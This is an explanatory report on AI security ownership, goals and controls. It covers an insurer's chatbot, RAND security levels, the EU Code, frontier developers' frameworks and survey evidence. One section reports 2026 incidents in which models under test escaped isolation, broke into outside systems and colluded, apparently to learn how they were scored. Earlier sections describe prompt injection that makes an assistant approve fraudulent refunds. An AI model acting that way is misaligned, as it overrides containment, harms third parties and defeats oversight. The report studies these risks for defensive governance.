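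The case for the insurer's access limits doesn't depend on that experiment, because the rule in the study checked what a model wrote after it had seen the secret, while the access limits keep other customers' files away from the model entirely. The limits could still fail through a programming error, but engineers can look for such errors in ordinary code, and attackers can't bypass the limits by rewording their prompts.

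### Guesses about people and losses

The approval rule depends on people paying attention. Doshi and colleagues note that people who get too many confirmation requests approve them out of habit. Hidden instructions can also make an assistant describe a suspicious e-mail as legitimate, so the person approving a refund should see the original e-mail and the customer's payment history, as well as the assistant's summary.

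The rule stops working if staff miss more than a quarter of the fraudulent requests. An attacker who asks for £50 always gets it, while one who asks for £200 gets, on average, £200 multiplied by the chance that staff miss the fraud. Above a quarter, asking for £200 is more profitable. If staff missed half, the 40 e-mails would cost the insurer £4,000 a month instead of £2,000. The insurer could estimate how often staff miss fraud by inserting a few fake requests each month.

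The number of malicious e-mails is another guess. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was, so the insurer can't base an estimate on it. If 400 malicious e-mails arrived each month instead of 40, fraud with both controls would rise to £1,000. An attacker could also get around the £50 rule by splitting one large request into four small ones. Limiting the total each customer can receive in a month would prevent this.

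The example puts no price on a disclosed file. The insurer could guess at fines and compensation, but the director would find it hard to put the harm to a customer in pounds. This is one reason to write the second goal as a limit of zero instead of a sum of money. A limit of zero also makes the choice of control less sensitive to bad guesses, because the insurer would want the same access limits whether it expected four malicious e-mails a month or 4,000.

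### Goals that get in the way of useful work

Controls can make an AI system less useful, and that loss may be greater than the harm they prevent. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of genuine e-mails, it would block about 400 of them a month, along with 38 malicious ones. More than nine out of ten blocked e-mails would be from genuine customers, some of them reporting a burst pipe or a car accident. The insurer would have to pay someone to read the blocked e-mails or accept that some customers will wait.

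The access limits have a similar drawback, because they stop the assistant from helping a daughter who writes about her father's policy, or a garage that asks whether it may start a repair. If 3% of e-mails are like this, staff have to answer 1,200 a month themselves, which takes 100 hours at five minutes each. The insurer could reduce the work by letting customers register people who may ask about their policies, though each registration would create another address to protect.

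More ambitious agents could lose much more of their usefulness. The Record reports that even a proponent of one safeguard David C mentions acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy and usefulness in exchange for stronger guarantees, but their rules would still allow safe actions automatically. The rules would block unacceptable actions and require confirmation only when an action is ambiguous or the stakes are high.

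The insurer could do the same. The assistant might answer questions about opening hours without any check, pay small refunds automatically, pass larger ones to staff and never open another customer's file. The director has to set these limits.

### Revising the goals after testing

Suppose the head of AI security tests the assistant before launch with attacks that adapt, and finds that the filter stops 80% of them. With the approval rule, expected fraud would then be £400 a month. That is still below the £500 limit, but fraud would exceed the limit in any month with eleven or more successful e-mails, which is about 16% of months.

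The team can adjust the controls without changing the goal. OWASP describes this tuning as continuous and based on simulated tests and experience from live use. For example, the insurer could require approval above £25 instead of £50. Expected fraud would fall to £200 a month, and exceeding the limit would take 21 successful e-mails. But staff would have more refunds to check, so the director should compare the cost of those checks with the cost of improving the filter.

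The director could also raise the tolerated loss to £1,000. This is reasonable if the original figure was a guess and the assistant turns out to save the insurer £30,000 a month, but much less so if the only reason is that the assistant failed its test. Testers and engineers can propose a looser goal, but only the owner should be able to approve one. The insurer should record the old figure, the new figure and the reason, so that later readers can judge whether new information justified the change.

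Tests can also show that the goals are incomplete. A tester might persuade the assistant to tell a customer that their policy covers flood damage when it doesn't. The assistant has still met all three goals, because no money has left the insurer and no file has leaked, but the insurer may face a dispute after the next flood. The director could add a fourth goal about false promises, and the team would have to look for controls again. A standard paragraph of policy wording, inserted by ordinary software, would probably help more than the filter or the access limits.

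After the tests, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. Common Criteria says that the owners of assets should be able to defend this decision by showing that the controls would counter the threats if they worked as described, and that they do work as described. The insurer's filter might fail the second condition, because it stops 80% of attacks instead of 95%. The approval rule would fail the first condition for the policy files, since it could work perfectly and still not protect them.

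The director can accept the remaining refund risk, which is well within the insurer's £50,000 limit for business owners. Accepting the risk of disclosure falls to the managing director, because the policy files contain medical details. The signed statement should describe what could still go wrong, such as a programming error in the access limits or a fraudster changing a registered address by telephone. It should not say that disclosure is impossible just because the goal is zero disclosures.

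The managing director may refuse to accept the risk. David C advises that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Instead of abandoning the assistant, the insurer could launch a version that has no access to policy files, answers general questions and passes everything else to staff. That version would be less useful, but the insurer could add access to the files later if the tests gave the managing director enough reason to accept the risk.

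## How do frontier AI developers assign security duties and set security goals?

The insurer could put a figure on most of its losses. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can hardly do that for its main asset, the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer can close the account of a customer who misuses the model online, but it can't get copied weights back. The loss it can tolerate is therefore close to zero, and it mainly has to decide which attackers it must be able to keep out.

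### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the US research institute RAND, provides a scale for setting security goals. It first sorts attackers by the people, time, money and access they could bring to a single operation. It then lists ways of stealing weights and estimates which attackers could use each. Finally, it defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and suggests measures for each.

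| Level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop | Rough size of the operation | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations on a routine operation | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
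| SL5 | The best of those organisations on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion |

Choosing a security level also means acknowledging which attacks the developer can't withstand. A board that approves SL3 tells its engineers to plan for a bribed colleague and accepts that a determined state could probably steal the model weights.

The measures are only an estimate of what it takes to stop each attacker. A company could adopt every measure suggested for SL3 and still lose its weights to a criminal group that had found a new method. A company can test SL3 fairly realistically by hiring ten good hackers for a few months, but nobody can hire 1,000 people with a state's resources to test SL5. A claim to have reached SL5 would therefore rest largely on argument.

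Developers aiming for a high level also have a practical reason to set that goal early, because some of what SL5 requires, such as secure buildings and special hardware, takes years to plan and obtain. A developer that waits until a model is dangerous enough to need SL5 will have to leave it poorly protected or stop using it in the meantime. Simpler problems need fixing sooner. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops.

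RAND has since applied the same method to know-how, such as an unpublished way of training models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways of stealing it and proposes five more security levels, also matched to attackers. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. RAND describes the protection a particular insight would probably need but doesn't prescribe one level for every developer, so each developer still has to choose.

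Other work addresses how to get developers to the higher security levels. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to achieve SL5 in the United States. A separate RAND report examines how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries enforce security standards, and finds that successful schemes need capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and enforcement. A scale of attackers provides only part of the clear requirements.

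### The Security Goal in the EU's Code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes this kind of goal a formal commitment. It is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models, such as helping people carry out large cyberattacks. Its drafters assumed that it would affect only about 5 to 15 companies.

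A company that signs the chapter must define a Security Goal, which names the "threat actors" its protections are supposed to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. It must also account for what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The next measure commits the company to security mitigations that meet the goal.

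The mitigations therefore depend on the goal, but the Code doesn't require companies to finish writing the goal before they install anything. An appendix lists protections that every signatory needs whatever its goal, including multi-factor authentication, regular software updates, encryption, background checks and a register of every device that holds the weights. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code thus combines a goal with baseline protections, much like the approach that suits the insurer.

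The Code doesn't set a minimum level of attacker that companies must defend against. Its definition of the security goal doesn't mention hostile states, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects attacks from them. A company could choose an easy goal, but it would have to justify the choice. Before putting a model on the market, it normally has to give the Commission's AI Office a report describing the goal, the mitigations and how they meet it. The report also covers how far the mitigations align with relevant guidance, such as the RAND study, which the Code cites as an example. The AI Office could then question a company that expects its next model to help with cyberattacks but still plans to defend only against amateurs.

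If the systemic risks are unacceptable, the company must not proceed. It has to restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations and assess the risks again. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The Code also requires companies to define who is responsible for systemic risk. It describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

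| Responsibility | The work | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with parts passed down to their managers |
| Support and monitoring | Help with this work, check it and carry out risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
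| Assurance | Tell the board or council whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

This gives ownership to the people whose projects create the risk, as the insurer does with its director of customer service. The person who monitors them has no launch of their own at stake. Under the Code, the company should also give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, so that a risk officer doesn't have to ask the research team for time to test its model.

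The arrangement doesn't guarantee one accountable owner. The head of research and the head of product could both own the risks of the same model, and the Code doesn't specify who decides if they disagree about releasing it. The company only has to report how it made the decision. The four responsibilities also concern systemic risk as a whole, and the Code doesn't require any particular executive to choose the Security Goal.

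A signatory must describe in its safety and security framework how it has allocated responsibility. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Training may be well under way by then, and the weights may already be worth stealing. A company that wants a security owner in place when the risk begins should appoint one before training starts.

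CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in 2025 that the chapter's minimum standard went far beyond what the industry was doing. It said the chapter's value would depend on how many companies adopted it, since signing is voluntary.

### What the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026

The AI Act itself is binding. Its duties for companies that provide general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines since 2 August 2026.

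Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay up to €300 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, which might cost a large developer more than the fine.

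These penalties are for breaking the Act, so a company can't be fined merely for not signing the Code. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity and loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. A developer without a written Security Goal would have to show in some other way that it protects its models adequately, which would be hard without explaining whom it protects them from.

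### What three developers have committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks for dealing with severe risks from their models. They revise these documents often, so the date of each commitment matters.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI wants to protect critical assets, including model weights, training data and customer data, from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise. The framework doesn't specify which attackers OpenAI expects to withstand, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the company is aiming for SL2 or SL4. OpenAI may still have a specific goal, because the framework is a public summary and the Code puts the details in a report to the AI Office.

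The framework's section on responsibility names companies and a board, but no individual. One OpenAI company is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland for complying with the EU Code, under the oversight of its own board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In a RACI chart, the group would be consulted and "leadership" would be accountable. To identify the owner, an outsider would need to know which leader signs the decision.

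OpenAI doesn't deploy a model while the remaining risk is too high. For models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the models. These early safeguards matter for security because a model can be stolen, or can cause harm in a test, long before customers use it.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the security standard for its most capable models at the time was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that singled out the company. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions about whether safeguards were good enough. In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back training whenever its safeguards fell short.

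In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would wait at least six weeks before pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic had decided these models needed better security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) than it had at the time. The main purpose of the delay was to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights. Amodei says no incident prompted it.

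This is an unusually clear case of a developer setting a standard, finding that it fell short and postponing the work that would create the risk. Anthropic made this choice on its own and could choose differently next time. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps, and proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The goal rises with the model's capabilities, as the EU Code also expects. Google DeepMind leaves the decisions to its corporate governance bodies. It treats the security levels as recommendations for the whole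 industry and warns that it may not adopt some measures unless other developers do.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) | Leadership, advised by a staff group and overseen by a board committee | Corporate governance bodies (2025) |
| Security goal | Stop most attackers, but not states that single it out (2025); a higher standard for the next model (2026) | Protect weights, training data and customer data; no attacker named in public | SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do (2025) |
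| If protection falls short | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks (2026) | No deployment while the remaining risk is too high | No release until a governance body accepts the safety case; security levels are recommendations (2025) |

Google DeepMind's dependence on its rivals is partly justified. If three companies have models that could help build a biological weapon, and one of them is easy to steal, strong security at the other two prevents much less harm. Rules that apply to all the companies may therefore be needed, because the first to improve its security pays the full cost while the benefit depends on the others.

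### The White House Accord

In September 2026, companies took a step towards common rules in the United States by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

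| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Each company hires an outside auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |

The companies therefore have to choose people before common standards for controls exist. This gives the new teams a chance to influence the standards, but auditors will have no common minimum to check against in their first month. The auditors could start by asking each company what its own security goal is and whether it has met it. The deadlines also leave the companies to settle the main question about ownership, which is whether a safety team, however good its work, has the authority to stop a launch.

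Outside auditors would provide what the EU Code calls assurance. Anthropic has gone further by working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed the company to this in an earlier essay, and notes that the Accord advocates similar steps for the industry. An embedded evaluator can see how a test environment works in practice, while an auditor who reads only the company's documents may know only how it was supposed to work.

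### When models under test reached outside systems

Several incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements. In July, OpenAI was evaluating its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards so that testers could see everything the models could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

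METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the misconfiguration, but also judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

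These two explanations call for different fixes. The people who run the test environment can correct a wrong setting, while the people who train the model have to deal with its recklessness. A company needs both fixes, because a well-behaved model may still run in a badly configured environment, and a reckless one may find a weakness that nobody knew about. The accounts from OpenAI, METR and Anthropic concern containment and the models' behaviour, so they aren't evidence that any of these tests lacked an owner.

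These cases show a limit of goals that name an attacker. RAND's levels are about protecting the weights from thieves, but in these cases a danger inside the company harmed others outside it. A developer could reach SL4 and still run a test that harms someone else. The EU Code partly covers this risk by counting models among possible insider threats and calling for companies to isolate them. But its security commitment is mainly about theft and unauthorised access or release. Harm to another company's systems falls under the Code's separate rules on cyberattacks and loss of control.

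A developer therefore needs at least one more goal, such as preventing any model under test from affecting a system outside the test without permission. The threat model for this goal would include the model itself, and the assets to protect would include other people's computers. OpenAI's framework from May already listed running models in isolated environments and restricting their outgoing connections by default. Two months later, isolation failed in a test. The framework's list of controls couldn't show whether the isolation was strong enough for models whose safeguards had been deliberately reduced.

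The incidents also fit Anderson's rule about incentives. OpenAI was in the best position to contain its models, but Hugging Face suffered part of the damage and had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI now proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, companies that offer AI applications and users each to secure the systems they control. Under that principle, developers would have to secure their own test environments, but the principle would not by itself determine who pays when a test damages a system that its owner had also secured poorly.

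Governments had little part in discovering the problem. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its new powers more actively.

### What changed after the incidents

Before it had a complete plan, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) attributes the company's new measures to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting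 its safety rules.

The pause gave research teams that wanted to resume their experiments a reason to help meet the new security standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It strengthened isolation, tightened network restrictions, reduced standing privileges and began testing its defences continuously. Many workloads stayed on hold until the company had moved them to better environments, and it prioritised work on safety and alignment.

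Despite these measures, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. In October it decided that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that companies should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Writing even a rough safety case would force a company to state what "safe"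 means for that run, whereas listing its installed controls would not.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company keeps frontier training offline, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

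An auditor could check the 35-second figure in an unannounced drill, as with the insurer's 15-minute limit for switching off its e-mail assistant. But OpenAI measures from the moment someone gives the order, while the insurer measures from the first alert. If a person has to notice the problem and find someone with the authority to stop an expensive training run, that could easily take longer than 35 seconds. The automatic stop removes this delay when a model reaches the internet, but only if the monitoring detects the connection.

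## Are organisations that settle ownership first better protected?

Testing whether naming an owner early makes an organisation safer would require comparing many organisations that did so with many that didn't, and recording what later went wrong at each. A handful of incidents at frontier developers isn't enough. The main surveys of 2025 and 2026 don't make this full comparison, but several compare organisations by who is accountable for AI or how complete their AI policies are.

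### Accountability and dedicated controls

The survey most directly relevant to ownership comes from Zeltser and Yu, who created the AI Defense Matrix. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) says that over 300 security professionals responded. The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of their organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't established accountability yet.

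Respondents whose organisations hadn't established accountability were about twice as likely as those whose CISO was accountable to say that none of their AI assets had a dedicated control, meaning one set up specifically for that asset. Zeltser infers that many of these organisations haven't deliberately decided how to secure AI, and advises them to start by choosing who will decide.

This result fits the claim that ownership should come first, but Zeltser notes that the group is small. One in eight of 300 is about 38 people. If, for example, 20% of them had no dedicated control, compared with 10% where the CISO was accountable, the doubling would reflect a difference of about four people.

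There are also other explanations. A company that barely uses AI has little reason to name an owner or set up controls. A respondent who doesn't know who is accountable may not know about the controls either. A company without dedicated controls can still have some protection. For example, the insurer's ordinary database permissions limit what its chatbot can reach, even though nobody set them up for the chatbot.

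The respondents may not be typical. SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) invited anyone whose job includes securing AI to answer anonymously, and described the survey as a companion to the AI Defense Matrix. People who follow that kind of work probably think about AI security more than their peers do.

### How common it is to buy AI tools first

EXIN and other advisers describe companies that buy an AI security product before deciding what it is for. Zeltser and Yu's respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, then controls built in-house. They used AI-specific security products least often.

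IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Of 113 CISOs, 66% had a dedicated AI policy, but only 19% had defences against prompt injection and 15% filtered the model's outputs. Having a policy with few technical controls therefore seems more common than having AI security products with no policy. The mistake the advisers warn against may be real but less common than their stories suggest.

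These figures don't show what each company did first. A company could have bought one AI product in its first month and adapted a dozen older tools later. A company that adapts an old tool without a goal is also starting with controls, even if it spends less.

Zeltser and Yu's survey provides weak evidence that companies don't choose controls to prevent the losses they fear most. AI agents depend on software that connects the model to its tools, on the data that flows through the agents, and on the credentials they use. These assets were the least likely to have dedicated controls, yet respondents most often named the data and the credentials as their top worries. The gap could also exist because agents are new and hard to protect.

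### Policies, training and confidence

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) makes the boldest claim for governance. It draws on an online survey from summer 2025 with 300 responses from IT and security professionals. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

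Only 26% of respondents said their organisation had comprehensive policies for governing AI security. The table combines figures from the announcement and from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025).

| | Comprehensive policies | Partial guidelines | Policies in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in protecting AI systems | 48% | 23% | 16% |
| Already training staff on AI tools | 65% | 27% | 14% |
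| Early adopters of agentic AI | 46% | 25% | 12% |
| Have tested AI for security work | 70% | 43% | 39% |
| Use agentic AI for cybersecurity | 40% | 11% | 10% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. About 78 people had comprehensive policies, so if they were a random sample, the 65% figure for training would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

"Predictor" is still too strong, because the same questionnaire covered both the policies and the results. The survey's creators were more careful in an interview for Techstrong TV's *AI Security*. Hillary Baron of the Alliance spoke of associations, and Anton Chuvakin of Google said governance was correlated with success.

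Most of the results also have little to do with protection. Three of the five rows measure how much an organisation uses AI. An insurer that lets its chatbot pay refunds counts as an early adopter of agentic AI, but it has also given fraudsters a new target. A comprehensive policy may itself require staff training, in which case the training row partly measures the policy again. Confidence is the only row about protecting AI systems, and more than half of the respondents with comprehensive policies didn't describe themselves as confident.

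An organisation can also have a comprehensive AI policy without an accountable owner. The insurer, for example, could have 40 pages of rules on AI but nobody with the authority to refuse to launch the chatbot.

Both sponsors have a stake in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that companies with unfinished policies adopt a framework such as its own AI Controls Matrix or Google's SAIF.

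### Does leadership matter more than controls?

In August 2026, Sandle's *AI risk is not just a technology problem* reported that new research showed why leadership matters more than controls. The research appears to be *CISO Perspectives on AI Risk*, a report by IANS and Artico Search released the same week on the same theme. That report is based on a survey of 113 CISOs in April and May 2026, according to Naidu's *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding*.

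CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*. Those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8. The survey also compared CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who were pessimistic:

| What the CISO reported | Optimists | Pessimists | Gap in percentage points |
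|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ownership of AI governance | 74% | 40% | 34 |
| Senior leaders with a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% | 32 |
| A security team that uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% | 32 |
| A fully staffed security team | 41% | 9% | 32 |
| Control of the AI security budget | 81% | 50% | 31 |

Mature programmes were associated with low current risk, while leadership and ownership were associated with optimism about the future. Because these are different outcomes, the figures don't show that leadership matters more than controls. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* says the factors behind the two outcomes are almost entirely different. A company that took the August headline literally might neglect its programme, the factor associated with low risk today.

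The five gaps are also nearly the same size. If clear ownership had a special effect, its gap should be much larger than the others, but it is only slightly larger than the gap for staffing. The gaps may be similar because all five depend on something else, such as money. A company with a generous security budget can fill its vacancies, train its team and give someone time to settle who owns what. Its CISO would probably be optimistic even if ownership made no difference.

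The small sample adds more uncertainty. Even if the 113 CISOs were a random sample and split evenly into optimists and pessimists, the true gap for ownership could be anywhere from about 17 to 51 points.

Steve Martano of Artico defends the survey by saying that most data on AI risk comes from vendors, while these answers come from the people who advise companies on it. That removes one bias, but a CISO who wants to control the AI security budget has a reason to say that controlling it makes the future look safer.

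### What breached organisations lacked

IBM's annual study is useful because it covers real breaches. IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed Ponemon Institute research on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), both familiar problems in ordinary software.

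The most quoted figure is that 68% of the organisations had no finished AI governance policy. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 35% had no policy and 33% were still developing one. The total was 63% in the previous year's study (IBM, 2025).

Every organisation in the study had been breached, so the study cannot show whether companies without policies are breached more often. That would require knowing how many organisations without a breach have a policy. For a rough comparison, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, reports that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy. Among the breached organisations in IBM's study, 32% had a finished policy. The two studies used different questions and respondents, so the six-point gap is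 very weak evidence that a policy helps.

In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, while 40% of all the organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. Of the 602 organisations, 21% (about 126) reported an AI-related breach, so about 10 of those had proper controls. About 241 organisations used access controls overall, which leaves about 231 among the other 476. If both questions used the same standard, 8% of the organisations that reported a breach had access controls, compared with 49% of the rest.

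The companies may not have judged their access controls by the same standard, and a company may be more likely to call its controls inadequate after someone has broken into its model. But a difference this large suggests that missing access controls contribute to breaches of AI systems. It supports restricting access immediately more than it supports naming an owner first, although somebody still has to decide who needs access.

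IBM's study provides less evidence about ownership. Only 19% of organisations reported that their governance and security teams worked together on AI, but respondents could select several answers, so teams in the other organisations didn't necessarily work separately.

ComplexDiscovery also lists the limits that the researchers acknowledge. They chose the sample by judgement, so margins of error don't apply, and they think the sample favours organisations with more mature security programmes. They didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part. IBM also sells identity and access management products, so it has a commercial interest in the findings on access controls.

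### Who could switch the system off

ISACA asked poll respondents how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, a more concrete question than how confident they felt. In a preview of the results, ISACA (2026) reported that 32% believed their organisation could do so within 60 minutes, 7% thought it would take longer, and 56% didn't know. In a later commentary, ISACA added that only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation tested regularly.

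In the same poll, 28% of respondents said the board or executives would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 18% said the chief information or technology officer, and 13% said the CISO. One in five didn't know.

With over 3,400 respondents, random error in these figures would be under two percentage points, but a large sample doesn't make the respondents better informed. An auditor may not know how fast the insurer can stop its chatbot, even if the engineer on call has done it twice. A "don't know" would be worrying only if it came from the engineer.

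ISACA's survey questions could help test whether naming an owner helps. If it does, respondents who know who is responsible should be more likely to have a tested shutdown process. ISACA's announcements report the two sets of answers separately, so they don't show whether this is true. ISACA sells credentials in AI auditing, security management and risk, so it gains if companies decide they need more of these skills.

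### The trouble with asking people about their own organisation

Apart from dates and counts of breaches, nearly all this evidence is people's descriptions of their own organisations. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) shows how much the answers can depend on who gives them. The SANS Institute put the same question to 536 IT and security practitioners and, separately, to 57 senior security leaders. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the practitioners.

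Bromiley interprets the gap as a real difference in perception. It could also be a difference between companies, since the leaders and practitioners didn't necessarily work for the same employers. With only 57 leaders, the true gap could plausibly be close to zero. But 44% of the leaders also said their organisation was in the early stages of writing AI governance policies, so some seem to have meant very little by "formal programme".

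A survey of 1,000 IT professionals by Heimdal, a security vendor, found a wider gap. In the United States, 29% of senior executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage that risk. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%. Surveys that ask only CISOs may therefore show more confidence than surveys of their staff would.

Respondents' temperament can make ownership and safety appear linked in a survey when they are not. Suppose half of all respondents are cheerful and half are gloomy. Cheerful people say yes to any favourable question 70% of the time and gloomy people 30% of the time, whatever the facts. Among those who report a clear owner, 58% will also say they are confident, compared with 42% of those who report no clear owner. Temperament alone would produce this 16-point gap.

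Companies also use the word "policy" for very different things. TechInformed describes a report by the security company Check Point in which 45% of organisations had documented AI security policies, but only 14% actively enforced and audited them. The share of organisations with a policy depends heavily on the question and on who answers it:

| Survey | What the organisation had | Share |
|---|---|---|
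| Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | Comprehensive policies for governing AI security | 26% |
| IBM, 2026 | A finished AI governance policy, at breached organisations | 32% |
| ISACA, 2026 | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
| Check Point | Documented AI security policies | 45% |
| IANS, 2026 | A dedicated, stand-alone AI policy, according to CISOs | 66% |

ISACA's figure rose from 28% to 38% in a year, while IBM's fell from 37% to 32%. IBM's study draws a new sample of organisations each year, so the fall doesn't mean that any company abandoned its policy.

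Accountability is also hard to measure. When Check Point asked who was primarily accountable for the risk, 44% of respondents chose the CISO or the security team, 40% chose a committee drawn from several departments, and 36% chose the CIO or other IT leaders. These add up to 120%, so some respondents must have named more than one primary owner.

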